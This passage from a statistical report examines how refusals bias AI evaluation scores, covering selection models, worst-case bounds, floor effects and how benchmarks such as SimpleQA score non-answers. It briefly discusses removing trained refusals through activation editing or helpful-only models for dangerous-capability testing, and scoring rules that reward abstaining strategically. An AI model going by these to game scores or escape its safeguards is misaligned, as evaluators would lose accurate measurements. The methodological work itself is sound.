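| Other | 50 | 5 | 45 | 36 | 0.80 |

If the scores are missing at random within each topic, A would have solved 40% of all the cybersecurity tasks and 80% of the others, for a no-refusal score of 0.60. The answered-only score of 0.70 is too high because most of the refused tasks came from the harder topic. An analyst who uses the three-branch regression to predict scores on refused tasks makes the same assumption, with the regression's predictors in place of the two topics.

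Now suppose that A attempted the cybersecurity questions about general concepts and refused the ones that called for a working attack. It might then have solved only 4 of the 35 refused tasks instead of the expected 14, which would make the no-refusal score 0.50 but leave the table unchanged. As *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains, data cannot refute the missing-at-random assumption, because checking it would require the missing scores.

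Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that the assumption is rarely credible outside an ideal randomized experiment. Refusals seem unlikely to satisfy it, since developers design them to depend on what a task asks for. But an evaluator can record much of what triggers a filter, such as the subject and whether the task asks for working code. The assumption becomes more plausible as those records get more complete, though it is hard to know when they are complete enough.

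### Heckman's selection model

*Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1977; final version in *Econometrica*, 1979) set out the standard method for data that are missing not at random. Heckman was studying women's wages, which researchers observe only for women who work. Having children affects whether a woman works, so in a regression on working women alone, children may appear to affect wages even if they don't. Similarly, a word that triggers refusals could appear to affect the quality of an AI model's answers.

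A selection model has two equations. In the answering equation, the AI model attempts a task if

*g* + *u* > 0,

where *g* depends on predictors such as topic and *u* stands for everything unmeasured that affects whether it answers. In the quality equation, the hidden value of the attempt is

*v* = μ + *e*,

where μ also depends on predictors and *e* stands for everything unmeasured that affects quality. Both *u* and *e* follow normal distributions with mean zero. The standard deviation of *u* is 1, that of *e* is σ, and the correlation between them is ρ. If ρ is positive, the AI model tends to attempt the tasks it would do best on, and the average over attempted tasks is too high. If ρ is negative, that average is too low.

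The size of the error follows from the normal distribution. When *u* and *e* are jointly normal, *e* equals ρσ*u* plus a part unrelated to *u*. Attempted tasks are those with *u* > −*g*, and the average of a standard normal variable above −*g* is

λ(*g*) = φ(*g*) / Φ(*g*),

which statisticians call the inverse Mills ratio. The average hidden value on attempted tasks is therefore

μ + ρσλ(*g*).

In the earlier worked example, the AI model has μ = 0.2, σ = 0.3 and a refusal rate of 30%, so the inverse Mills ratio is about 0.50. The true average of the hidden values over all tasks is 0.20, but the average over attempted tasks is 0.27 if ρ is 0.5 and 0.13 if ρ is −0.5. The ratio grows with the refusal rate, from 0.20 at a 10% refusal rate to 1.75 at 90%.

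Heckman's estimator has two steps. The analyst first fits a yes/no regression on all the tasks for whether the model answered, and uses it to calculate λ for each attempted task. The analyst then fits an ordinary regression of the scores on the usual predictors plus λ. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ, and predicting without the λ term gives an estimate of μ for every task, including the refused ones.

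An analyst can also fit both equations at once by maximum likelihood. Each refused task then contributes log Φ(−*g*), and each attempted one contributes the log density of its score plus

log Φ([*g* + ρ*e*/σ] / √(1 − ρ²)).

If ρ is zero, this term becomes log Φ(*g*), the log of the probability of answering, and the likelihood splits into two parts, as in a hurdle model. The quality equation needs a Tobit model if the scores include genuine zeros, and a binary regression if they are pass/fail.

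The correction sometimes makes little difference. In survey data on women aged 30 to 44, Heckman found evidence of important selection bias in estimates of how much women worked, but little in estimates of their hourly wages. Heckman also notes that if everyone has the same chance of being in the sample, the estimated effects of the predictors are unbiased and only the overall level is off. That error still matters here because the no-refusal score depends on the overall level.

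### Why the correction needs an exclusion restriction

The correction requires separate estimates of μ and ρσλ(*g*), which the regression often can't provide. If topic is the only predictor, model A's attempts supply two averages, one for cybersecurity and one for everything else, but there are three unknowns: the true average quality on each topic, and ρσ. Honoré and Hu (2020) point out in *Selection without Exclusion* that the two-step method cannot be used when the only predictor has two values.

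With a predictor that takes many values, such as the time a human expert would need, the method does produce an answer, because λ is slightly curved while the usual regression assumes that μ changes in a straight line. Any curve in the scores then counts as evidence of selection. But quality might follow a curve for other reasons, for instance if an AI model does well on every task under an hour and then gets worse quickly on longer ones. The particular curve of λ also comes from assuming a normal distribution, and confirming that assumption would require the missing scores for refused tasks.

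An exclusion restriction removes much of this dependence. It requires a variable that changes whether the AI model answers without changing how well it would answer. Suppose an evaluator randomly assigns tasks to a strict or a lenient setting of an outside filter. Similar tasks under the two settings have the same μ but different values of λ, so the difference in their average scores on attempted tasks helps estimate ρσ.

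Variables that affect whether a model refuses, but not how well it would do on the task, are hard to find in ordinary evaluation logs. Rewording a prompt may persuade an AI model to answer, but it can also make the task easier or harder. GPT-5.6 Sol solved far more of Cybench after the testers' account was verified, but verification would qualify only if nothing else about the service had changed in the meantime. Running every task twice, with and without something that suppresses refusals, is a cleaner design.

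Honoré and Hu drop both the exclusion restriction and the assumption of a normal distribution. They keep the rest of the selection model, including the assumption that the unmeasured factors are independent of the predictors, and calculate a range for a predictor's effect. In a simulated example where the true effect is 1, their range runs from 0.63 to 1.00. An older method with weaker assumptions gives 0.39 to 1.24. Honoré and Hu's method could help an evaluator who wants to know whether an AI model is worse at one type of task than another. It is less useful for estimating the no-refusal score, because the range applies to the difference between groups and not to the average itself.

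### How much the missing variable costs

Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured the damage in simulations. Howe generated 2,000 observations from a known curve with normal noise and hid about half of them, with the chance of being hidden linked to the noise. Neural networks then predicted outcomes and gave 90% intervals, which should contain the true outcome nine times in ten. The results below are for a correlation of 0.9, in regions where at most 30% of observations were visible. The bias can be compared with the standard deviation of the noise, which was 0.5.

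| Method | Exclusion restriction available? | Outcomes inside the 90% interval | Bias of the average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | Yes, but unused | 64.4% | 0.441 |
| Reweighting with the exact selection probabilities | Yes | 43.1% | 0.678 |
| Heckman, two-step | Yes | 88.9% | 0.002 |
| Heckman, two-step | No | 40.3% | 0.778 |
| Heckman, maximum likelihood | No | 84.7% | 0.582 |

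Reweighting gives more weight to the kinds of observation that are usually hidden, much as the topic calculation for model A did with cybersecurity. This corrects the mix of tasks, but it can't correct for bias when the visible cases within each kind are unusually good. Reweighting did worse than no correction because it gave the most weight to the cases where that bias was greatest.

In the last row of the table, the average prediction was off by more than the standard deviation of the noise. An analyst could easily miss this because the intervals contained 84.7% of outcomes, which looks nearly right. The intervals contained that many because they were very wide, since the five networks behind each prediction disagreed so much. The method also estimated the correlation as 0.14 when it was 0.9. Without an exclusion restriction, a flexible network can fit λ as part of its own curve, leaving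 almost no evidence that selection took place.

The good results are close to a best case, because the simulated noise was exactly normal, as the method assumes. Howe also tested the method on two real datasets, on house prices and wine quality, after hiding half of the records by a known rule. The two-step method still had the best-calibrated intervals of any realistic method in the regions with the most hidden records. But on the wine data, even networks trained on all the records gave intervals that were too narrow, which Howe attributes to non-normal noise.

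Howe then applied the selection model to AI benchmark results from the website Papers with Code. Researchers usually report a new method on only some of the standard datasets, so many combinations of method and dataset are blank. The model used the same predictors for whether a result appeared and how good it was, with no exclusion restriction. In 8 of 13 fits, the estimated correlation was exactly plus or minus 1. The likelihood was highest at the edge of the possible values, so these estimates don't show that the unmeasured reasons for reporting a result perfectly determine how good it is. Some of the other estimates were far apart, at 0.87 for a pair of image datasets and −0.90 for machine translation.

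Howe presents these fits as a warning about method, not as estimates of reporting bias. The blanks come from researchers' choices rather than refusals, but a model fitted to a refusal log has the same weakness if both equations use the same predictors. An analyst who gets a correlation at or near ±1 should not use the corrected scores.

### A range instead of a single estimate

An evaluator can avoid all of these assumptions by reporting a range. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so *q* does too. Putting *q* = 0 and then *q* = 1 into the formula for the no-refusal score gives

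(1 − *r*)*s* ≤ no-refusal score ≤ (1 − *r*)*s* + *r*.

The lower limit is the as-deployed score, and the upper limit is that score plus the refusal rate. For model A the range is 0.42 to 0.82. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* calls these worst-case bounds and proves that the data cannot rule out any value between them, because each value would be the no-refusal score under some possible set of results on the refused tasks. OpenAI counts refusals as successes, so it reports only the upper limit.

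The width of the range is always *r*. Adding more tasks makes the two limits more precise but narrows the range only if the AI model refuses a smaller share of the new tasks. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) recounts that the statistician William Cochran considered worst-case bounds for surveys in 1953 and dropped them because the results were often so conservative. His objection is fair when refusals are common. An AI model that refuses every task, as Claude Fable 5 did on Cybench, gets a range of 0 to 1. But with a refusal rate of 5%, the range is only 0.05 wide, which is smaller than the ordinary margin of error of about 0.10 in each direction for a score of 0.42 on 100 tasks.

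Worst-case bounds can also be more informative for comparing AI models than for comparing medical treatments. Each patient receives one treatment, so the outcome under the other is always missing, and worst-case bounds on the average effect of a treatment always include zero. Evaluators can give every task to both AI models. Model B refused nothing and scored 0.42, so A's no-refusal score on these tasks is at least as high as B's, however A would have done on the tasks it refused. If 10 of B's 58 zeros had been refusals, B's range would be 0.42 to 0.52, and the data would not show which model would score higher without refusals.

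### Narrowing the range with assumptions

Some assumptions much weaker than missing at random still help. Suppose A refuses 40 tasks, the evaluator gives them to A's fallback, and the fallback solves 10. If A is at least as able as the fallback on those tasks, then *q* is at least 0.25, and the no-refusal score is at least 0.42 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.52. This lower bound is also the combined score of A and its fallback, so an evaluation run with fallbacks already includes it. If the fallback also refuses some of the tasks and those refusals are scored as zero, the bound is lower than it could be but still valid.

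Economists use a similar assumption, monotone treatment response, which requires that a stronger treatment never gives any individual a worse outcome. Here A only has to do at least as well as the fallback on average. This weaker assumption is usually easy to defend because the fallback is normally a weaker model, and an evaluator can partly check it by running the fallback on the 60 tasks A attempted. If the fallback beats A on those tasks, the assumption is doubtful. If A wins, it could still be weaker on the refused subjects, for instance if its developer removed dangerous material from its training data.

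An upper limit needs a different assumption. Perhaps A would do no better on refused tasks than on attempted ones, either overall or within each topic. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* recommends showing how much each added assumption shrinks the range:

| Assumptions about model A | Lowest no-refusal score | Highest no-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| At least as able as its fallback on the refused tasks | 0.52 | 0.82 |
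| Also no better on refused tasks than on attempted ones | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Also no better on refused tasks within each topic | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Missing at random within each topic | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Stronger assumptions give more precise but less credible conclusions, a pattern Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. For model A, the assumption in the second row seems easy to accept. Those in the third and fourth rows depend on why the model refuses, and they would not hold if a filter blocked easy questions because their wording was alarming.

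An exclusion restriction can also narrow the range without assuming a normal distribution. In Manski's example, the patients of three doctors are assumed to have the same chance of surviving under a treatment. The ranges for that chance, one from each doctor's patients, are 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6, and 0.5 to 1. The true value must lie in all three, so it is between 0.5 and 0.6. An evaluator could assign tasks at random to filters that block different subjects, calculate a range for each group, and keep the overlap. With large groups, ranges that don't overlap would show that one of the filters affects quality as well as refusals.

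The range also narrows when only some of the missing data is related to the outcome, as *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (2024) shows. Suppose that 10 of A's 40 non-answers were lost connections that occurred at random among the tasks it was willing to attempt. A would have solved about 7 of those, so the range becomes 0.49 to 0.79. The analyst needs to know only the number of lost connections, not which tasks they affected.

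Predictions of the missing scores may also help. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) used language models' imperfect guesses about missing outcomes to tighten the bounds on an average. In a partly simulated customer-service experiment, this narrowed the bounds by about 89%. The method requires guesses that track the outcome and are related to whether it is missing only through the outcome itself. A second AI model's guess about a refused task could violate that condition if the alarming words that caused the refusal also affected the guess.

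### Does a refused task have a score?

All these methods assume that the AI model would have earned some score on each refused task. This is clearly true when an outside filter refused the task, because an evaluator with the right access can switch off the filter and send the same prompt to the same weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model behaves). The score may vary between attempts, but its average is well defined.

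A refusal learned in training has no such switch, because the weights that might solve the task also produce the refusal. To get an answer, the evaluator must change the prompt or the model, for example by training a helpful-only version or by editing activations as Lim and colleagues did. Different changes could easily lead to different scores on the same task, so each way of removing the refusals has its own no-refusal score.

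Training a model not to refuse could also make its answers better or worse. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) reports a similar side effect in models trained to abstain, which it compared with systems in which a separate step decides when to withhold an answer. The trained models seemed better, but mostly because they had become better at answering, not because they made better decisions about when to abstain. A helpful-only version is therefore good evidence about the original only if the two score about the same on the tasks that both attempt.

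Medical statisticians have a similar problem when patients die before a study can measure their quality of life. Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, argues that the quality of life of a dead patient is undefined, not missing, so there is nothing to estimate. Filling in a zero "conflates facts with value judgments", because it means deciding how death compares with a poor quality of life.

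Leaving out the patients who died does not solve the problem. In an example Rubin invented, 60% of patients survive with a drug and 40% without it. Quality of life averages 700 among survivors who took the drug and 750 among those who did not, so the drug seems to lower quality of life. But patients who would survive either way average 900 with the drug and 700 without it. The drug's average is low because it also keeps alive some very sick patients, who average 600 and would otherwise have died. Model A's lead over model B when we count only answered tasks may be misleading for the same reason.

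Rubin's solution, *principal stratification*, groups patients by what would happen to them under both treatments. For two AI models, this means grouping tasks by whether both models would attempt them, only one would, or neither would. Only the tasks that both attempt allow a direct comparison of quality. In medicine, researchers can't observe these groups because they never see the same patient both with and without the drug, so they can only put bounds on the effect. In Rubin's example, the bounds on the drug's effect for patients who would survive either way are −200 to 200. Assuming that the drug never kills anyone who would otherwise live narrows the bounds to −150 to 0. But the drug does kill some patients in this example, and the narrower bounds exclude the true effect of 200. Evaluators can usually observe the groups by running both AI models on every task, provided that refusals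 are fairly consistent between attempts.

A single dataset can contain both undefined and missing outcomes. *Causal Inference with Outcomes Truncated by Death and Missing Not at Random* (2024) analyzes a study of immune-cell counts, treating the counts as undefined for patients who died and as missing for survivors who skipped the follow-up. Evaluators could make the same distinction in their logs. A score is missing if the connection was lost or an outside filter blocked the attempt, but a trained refusal leaves the score undefined, at least until the evaluator specifies what change to the prompt or the model would remove the refusal.

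Evaluators have good reason to model only observed behavior, meaning how often the AI model refuses and how well it does when it attempts a task. Both are facts about the system as tested that another evaluator can check. A hurdle model on the refusal flag describes them without any claim about how the AI model would have done on the tasks it refused. An evaluator who wants one number can define an outcome that includes refusals, as the as-deployed score does. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) mentions a medical equivalent, an outcome that incorporates death. Rubin's objection to zeros still partly applies, because a zero treats refusing as no better than failing, even when the AI model was right to refuse.

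The case for comparing two AI models only on the tasks they both attempt is weaker for dangerous capabilities. Those tasks may be mostly harmless, while the concern is about what someone could do with the refused ones. Manski criticizes economists who give up on the quantity that matters and estimate a different one because the data can determine it. For dangerous capabilities, the score a model would get without refusals is still the right target, even if the data only place it within a wide range. The evaluator should specify how refusals would be removed and, where possible, run the refused tasks that way instead of relying on a regression.

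## Simulations and human test scores with floor effects

Researchers can use simulations to check whether a regression recovers the true values, because they choose those values themselves, generate scores from them and then impose a floor. Studies of people rarely have known true values, but they can include thousands of test-takers, far more than the number of AI models in most evaluations.

### How a floor distorts comparisons

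*t-Test and ANOVA for data with ceiling and/or floor effects* (Liu and Wang, 2020) reviewed 96 psychology articles that mentioned floor or ceiling effects. Among them, 19 of the 33 that used t-tests and 35 of the 50 that used analysis of variance (a test for differences among group averages) treated the affected scores as exact measurements.

Liu and Wang then simulated two groups of 25 to 500 people each, with normally distributed true scores. A ceiling cut off the top 10%, 20% or 30% of the first group's scores. They generated 1,000 datasets for each condition. When the true distribution is symmetric, a floor has the same effects in mirror image.

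They compared four methods. The first treats scores at the limit as real, the second drops them, and the third is Tobit. The fourth is their own correction, which drops the scores at the limit but uses the share dropped to work out the mean and standard deviation of each group's full bell curve. These are the results with 200 people per group and 20% of the first group at the ceiling. The effect is the difference between the group means, measured in standard deviations.

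| Method | False positives, equal spread | False positives, unequal spread | Bias in an effect of 0.5, equal spread | Bias in an effect of 0.5, unequal spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat limit scores as real | 4.4% | 33.3% | −6% | −44% |
| Drop limit scores | 4.0% | 93.3% | −28% | −118% |
| Tobit | 4.3% | 11.4% | −2% | −24% |
| Liu and Wang's correction | 3.2% | 2.6% | +2% | +4% |

A false positive here means finding a difference between groups whose true means are equal, which should happen about 5% of the time. When the second group's standard deviation was 1.5 times the first's, only the correction kept the false positive rate down. The pattern was almost the same in an analysis of variance with three groups.

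A floor raises a group's average by cutting off its low tail, and the increase is larger for a group with a longer tail. In the earlier example, an AI model's hidden values had a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and its attempts averaged 0.245. With the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.45, they would average 0.297, so the more variable AI model would look better.

This version of Tobit produced false positives because it used a single standard deviation for both groups. Liu and Wang suggest letting the standard deviation differ between groups. This is also the better choice for comparing AI models, since there is no reason to expect their scores to be equally spread.

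Dropping scores at the limit was by far the worst method, and it reversed the direction of the effect when spread was unequal. Deleting every zero from an AI evaluation to remove refusals is the same mistake, because it also removes the genuine zeros.

Some of Tobit's apparent bias probably arises because Liu and Wang calculated its effect sizes from the t statistic, which shrinks when a ceiling removes information. With equal spread and 30% of the first group at the ceiling, an effect of 0.8 came out 11% too small, yet the 95% confidence intervals for the difference in means contained the true value 94% of the time. Both Tobit and the correction did less well on skewed scores because both assume a normal distribution when reconstructing the missing tail.

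Liu and Wang also applied the methods to data from 608 adults who tried to recall 12 words. In the middle-aged group, 31% got perfect scores, compared with 16% of the older group. They report that dropping the perfect scores made the difference between these two groups disappear, with an effect of 0.05, compared with 0.83 to 0.89 under the other methods. But the averages they list for the remaining people, 9.73 and 8.99 words, imply an effect of about 0.5, so dropping the scores probably distorted the result less in this example than they report.

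### Slopes, and low scores that are not at the floor

A floor also weakens the estimated effects of predictors. Zhu and Gonzalez (2017), in *Modeling Floor Effects in Standardized Vocabulary Test Scores*, simulated 1,000 test-takers grouped like pupils in classrooms, with between 0% and 25% of the scores at the floor. They generated 500 datasets for each floor share and compared an ordinary multilevel regression, one with robust standard errors, and a multilevel Tobit.

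The ordinary regression underestimated the effects, and the underestimation grew with the share of scores at the floor. Robust standard errors left the estimates unchanged because they adjust only the margin of error. Tobit's estimates had essentially no bias, and its standard errors were off by only about 1%. This was a best case for Tobit, since the data followed its assumptions exactly.

In theory, when predictors are normally distributed, an ordinary slope underestimates the true slope by about the share of scores at the floor, so a true slope of 0.75 becomes roughly 0.56 with 25% at the floor. The paper also reports that the three methods' confidence intervals contained the true value almost equally often, which is hard to reconcile with a bias this large in a sample of 1,000.

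Zhu and Gonzalez also analyzed a trial of a reading program for 252 preschool children from low-income, mostly Spanish-speaking families in Texas. On two English vocabulary tests with a national average of 100, the children averaged 64 and 56, and about 60% scored in the "extremely low" range on each. The ordinary regression showed no benefit, but the Tobit regression showed one on the second test, which measures the words children can produce. Zhu and Gonzalez conclude that ignoring the floor can hide a real benefit.

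The evidence for that is weak. The regression with robust standard errors showed the same benefit, although its only adjustment for the floor is to the margin of error. The two parts of the study also disagree, because ignoring the floor made standard errors too small in the simulation but larger than the other methods' in the children's data.

It is also doubtful that many children scored at the floor. On the second test, the lowest recorded score was 20 and the standard deviation was 24. If the scores followed a bell curve, only about 7% would be at or below 20. A score of 40 is low, but the test has still measured it. Tobit helps with scores at the limit, so an analyst should count those before using it.

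### Floor scores from two sources

*Estimating Growth Using the Censored-Inflated Structural Equation Model with Floor Effects Data* (McKinley, 2010) tested a censored mixture model of growth over time. The model fits one growth curve to the hidden scores and another to the chance that a separate process puts a student at the floor. McKinley simulated reading scores for grades 3 to 5, using values from a state's test records, and varied the number of students (1,000, 5,000 or 10,000), the share of scores at the floor, and the precision of the numerical calculations. This gave 36 conditions with 100 datasets each. One chapter lists the floor shares as 5% to 20%, and another lists them as 1% to 20%.

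The censored mixture gave far less biased estimates than a linear growth model. Its average bias for the starting level was 0.01%, compared with −15% for the linear model. For the unexplained variance in the third year, its average bias was −5%, compared with −154% for the linear model. A bias below −100% means the linear model's average estimate was negative, which is impossible for a variance.

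McKinley simulated data with the same structure that the censored mixture assumes, which gave that model an advantage. Some of the linear model's results also look wrong. The true scores fell by 0.67 points a year from an average of about 297, but the reported bias implies that the linear model estimated a rise of roughly 378 points a year, which no sensible fit to these scores would give. The censored mixture was probably more accurate, but the study doesn't reliably show by how much.

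The least precise numerical setting often gave standard errors that were much too small, so analysts should check that their results hold at a finer setting. McKinley also warns against using the model with fewer than 1,000 students. For comparison, six AI models tested on Cybench's 39 tasks provide only 234 combinations of model and task.

*Two-Part Factor Mixture Modeling* (Kim and Muthén, 2009) analyzes a questionnaire on aggressive behavior with a hurdle model that also sorts people into classes nobody defined in advance. The same method could sort AI models by their patterns of zeros, but the analyst would still have to interpret the classes. Without refusal flags, a class with many zeros might contain AI models that often refuse, models with low ability, or both.

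### Why the card game needed a mixture

In *A Censored Mixture Model for Modeling Risk Taking*, Dijkstra, Tiemeier and colleagues studied 4,538 nine-year-olds who played a card game. In each round, a child could turn over up to 32 cards, earning points for each one until the child stopped or hit a loss card. The researchers wanted to know how many cards the child intended to turn over, but 68% of rounds ended early with a loss card. For those rounds, the model uses the probability that the child intended to turn over at least that many cards.

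A single smooth distribution didn't fit the children's choices, for two reasons. First, some numbers were unusually popular: zero, multiples of four (which completed rows or columns), ten, and 31. The model gives these extra probability, and the extra zeros probably come from children who preferred not to play. Second, the children differed in their appetite for risk in ways that nobody had measured, so the model divides them into four groups with different averages:

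| Group | Share of children | Average cards turned over | Average cards intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| 2 | 28% | 7.7 | 11.0 |
| 3 | 36% | 10.0 | 18.7 |
| 4 | 27% | 11.7 | 37.5 |

The observed counts show little of the difference between the groups because the boldest children hit loss cards most often. But the model extrapolates using a distribution with no upper limit, so its estimate for the last group, the boldest children, is higher than the number of cards in the game.

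The researchers chose four groups partly by judgment. The fit kept improving slightly as they added groups, and they stopped there because each group was reasonably large and had a clearly different average. The model's predictions closely matched the overall distribution of choices among children it had not been fitted to, which supports it as a description of the sample but doesn't show that there are four natural types of child.

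Dijkstra and colleagues also simulated 500 datasets for each of two sets of true values. Each dataset had 500 simulated children in two groups. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true values 91% to 96% of the time. To save computing time, they started each fit from the true values, which would be unknown in a real analysis.

The method works here because the loss cards are placed at random, so their positions are unrelated to the child's intentions. Every interrupted round still gives a minimum for the intended number. When a time limit stops an AI agent after six steps of a ten-step attack, the result similarly gives a minimum for the number of steps it could complete, as long as the time ran out for reasons unrelated to how well it was doing. A refusal at the start gives no such minimum and usually depends on the content of the task.

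### When people skip questions

People taking tests often leave questions blank, and marking a blank as wrong creates the same problem as scoring a refusal as zero. Holman and Glas's *Modelling Non-ignorable Missing-data Mechanisms with Item Response Theory Models* (2005) treats the tendency to answer as a second trait alongside ability. This approach resembles the earlier pair of equations that gave each AI model a refusal tendency and an ability, but it also estimates the correlation between the two traits across test-takers. If weaker students skip more questions, a student's blanks are evidence about ability. In the paper's simulations, ignoring the blanks caused more bias when the correlation was stronger, and modeling both traits reduced that bias.

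*Dealing With Omitted and Not-Reached Items in Competence Tests* (Pohl, Gräfe and Rose, 2014) compared ways of handling unanswered questions, using data from Germany's National Educational Panel Study. Skipping reflected a single tendency across questions, and this tendency was related to ability, so the answers were not missing at random. Even so, leaving the blanks out gave about the same results as modeling the tendency to skip, while marking blanks as wrong distorted the results.

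An invented student shows how this can happen. Out of 40 equally hard questions, the student answers 30, gets 21 right and skips 10. Suppose that the average student would solve half of the questions, and that ability has a standard deviation of 1 on the log-odds scale. Suppose also that skipping has a correlation of −0.4 with ability, and this student's tendency to skip is two standard deviations above average. The estimated chance of solving a question then depends on how the analyst treats the blanks:

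| Treatment of the 10 blanks | Estimated chance of solving a question |
|---|---|
| Left out | 68% |
| Modeled with a second trait | 64% |
| Marked as wrong | 52% |

The student's thirty answers provide much more information about ability than the tendency to skip does, so the second trait makes only a small difference. It would matter more if the student had answered only a few questions, or if skipping and ability were more strongly related.

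### Simulated refusals in AI evaluations

In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) simulated an AI evaluation with missing answers. In the basic setup, 1,000 AI models answered 1,000 pass/fail questions, with the chance of success depending on the AI model's ability and the question's characteristics. They then deleted answers in three patterns and compared five methods of estimating abilities, none of which modeled why answers were missing. They repeated each condition 50 times.

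In the first pattern, answers went missing completely at random, at rates of up to 80%. The paper uses this pattern to represent slow connections, rate limits and safety refusals, though including refusals is odd because they depend heavily on content. In the second pattern, the chance that an answer went missing depended on the positions of the AI model and the question in the table. Accuracy fell as more answers went missing, but four of the five methods performed about equally well.

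The third pattern imitates questions that trigger safety mechanisms. The simulation flagged some questions at random and kept only the correct answers to them. The conventional statistics package *mirt* failed to produce estimates. Qu and colleagues report that their method still ranked the AI models well and estimated the underlying scores accurately.

This third pattern imitates safety refusals poorly. A filter blocks questions whether or not the AI model would have answered them correctly, while the simulation is closer to a model that abstains whenever it would make a mistake. In the report's notation, *q* is zero, so scoring the missing answers as zero gives exactly the right average. Suppose an AI model would solve half of 100 questions, including 10 of 20 flagged ones. Deleting its 10 wrong answers to the flagged questions raises its answered-only score to 0.56, but its as-deployed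 score stays at the correct 0.50.

The pattern also leaves each flagged question with only correct answers. The question's estimated easiness can then rise without limit, because a higher value always fits a little better. This probably explains why *mirt* failed. It also means that any estimate another method returns for such a question depends on where the calculation starts and stops.

The rankings were tested under easier conditions than in practice, because every AI model kept all its answers to the unflagged questions and the same questions were flagged for every model. Developers have different refusal policies, so one model may refuse a question that a competitor answers.

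### Few AI models, with refusals set by policy

The results about floor effects apply fairly well to AI models, because they depend on the distribution of scores and not on who earned them. When an evaluator studies a single AI model, the sample is the set of tasks, which may number in the hundreds. The evaluator still needs to first use the refusal flag to remove refusals, then check whether the remaining scores are skewed.

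The two-trait model for skipped questions is much harder to transfer to AI evaluations. It estimates how skipping relates to ability by comparing many students who decide more or less independently which questions to skip. With six AI models, a correlation would have to exceed 0.81 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level. That threshold assumes the six models are independent, but several may be versions of the same system, with similar training and the same refusal policy.

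A single tendency to refuse may not describe AI models well either. One model can refuse nearly every request for attack code but answer every chemistry question, while another developer's model does the reverse. The refusal equation would then need a separate term for each combination of developer and topic, and a small benchmark may not have enough tasks to estimate them.

Students tend to skip questions they find difficult, but a developer can change an AI model's refusal rate by adjusting a filter, without changing the model's ability. Developers may also put the strictest filters on their most capable models, in which case frequent refusals would be a sign of high ability. A correlation between nonresponse and ability estimated from students, or from AI models released under an older policy, could therefore move the estimated ability in the wrong direction.

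## How published AI evaluations count refusals and what predicts them

Evaluators have no common rule for refusals, and many do not state the one they used. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, published in October 2026, compares nine automated persuasion tests, seven of them from academic studies. Five of those seven studies do not mention refusals. Of the remaining two, one counts refusals as failed generations and the other measures them as a separate safety outcome.

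### Scoring rules in use

Scoring software such as Inspect usually scores a refusal as zero. Studies of bias and classification often leave refusals out, and a few evaluators impute them by filling in a likely answer. Factual-knowledge benchmarks tend to put non-answers in a separate category.

OpenAI's SimpleQA, a 2024 set of short factual questions, marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. It reports the share correct overall, the share correct among attempted questions, and the harmonic mean of the two. With *C* correct and *I* incorrect answers to *N* questions, that mean is

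2*C* / (*N* + *C* + *I*).

AA-Omniscience, which the testing company Artificial Analysis launched in 2025, penalizes errors more directly. It adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer, and gives nothing for a non-answer. The rules give quite different pictures of model A, which refused 40 of 100 tasks and solved 42, and model B, which refused none and also solved 42:

| Treatment of refusals | Model A | Model B |
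|---|---|---|
| Score as zero | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Leave out | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Impute each topic's success rate | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| SimpleQA's harmonic mean | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Correct minus incorrect, per question | 0.24 | −0.16 |

An extra guess raises the score under SimpleQA's rule if its chance of being right is more than half the current score, and under the last rule if that chance is above 50%. Both rules reward a model for declining to answer when its chance of being right is low, which makes more sense for abstentions than for policy refusals. If an outside filter blocked A's 40 tasks, A's lead of 0.40 in the last row comes entirely from being blocked. Evaluators can let readers choose a rule by publishing the numbers of correct, incorrect and refused tasks. Those three counts are enough to calculate every row except the one that depends on topic.

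### How much the rule changes a ranking

The persuasion study ran its nine tests on the same fifteen models to see whether the tests ranked them in the same order. The main analysis scored refusals and empty responses as zero but left out output the test could not read, on the grounds that this reflects formatting and not persuasiveness. Among the eight tests that gave reliable results, the average rank correlation between two tests was 0.252, where 1 means identical rankings. Leaving out the refused and empty attempts raised it to 0.342. The 95% interval for the increase was 0.06 to 0.14, so the change is unlikely to be noise, but the tests still agreed only weakly.

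Nearly all of the increase came from three of the 120 combinations of model and test. In MakeMeSay, a model has to trick another model into saying a secret word. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game, and removing that one result accounts for 0.054 of the 0.090 increase. Most of the rest came from MakeMePay, in which a model plays a con artist asking for money. Fable 5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B refused nearly every episode. Most of the other combinations had no refusals, so an average refusal rate across the study would have made the problem look much smaller.

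Excluding unscored attempts also leaves fewer items with a score for every model. In MakeMePay, no episode had a score for all fifteen models. In a debate test that was already too unreliable for the main analysis, excluding all unscored attempts cut the number of shared questions from 185 to 77, and the test's reliability fell from 0.74 to 0.39.

These figures cover only direct refusals. In another test, models had to write a persuasive paragraph for a false claim, and GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright but corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. Counting both outright refusals and corrections, models declined to write between 12% and 84% of the paragraphs as asked. When the researchers scored only the paragraphs that supported the claim, Sol succeeded 91% of the time, against a median of 63% across models, and the test's average correlation with the other tests rose from −0.26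 to 0.38. The original ranking clearly depended more on whether models complied than on their skill, although Sol may have complied when the claims were easiest to defend, which would raise its 91% score.

More capable models declined this task more often, with a rank correlation of 0.76 between capability and the share declined. A method built for students, which treats non-answers as a sign of low ability, would have badly underestimated these models' ability.

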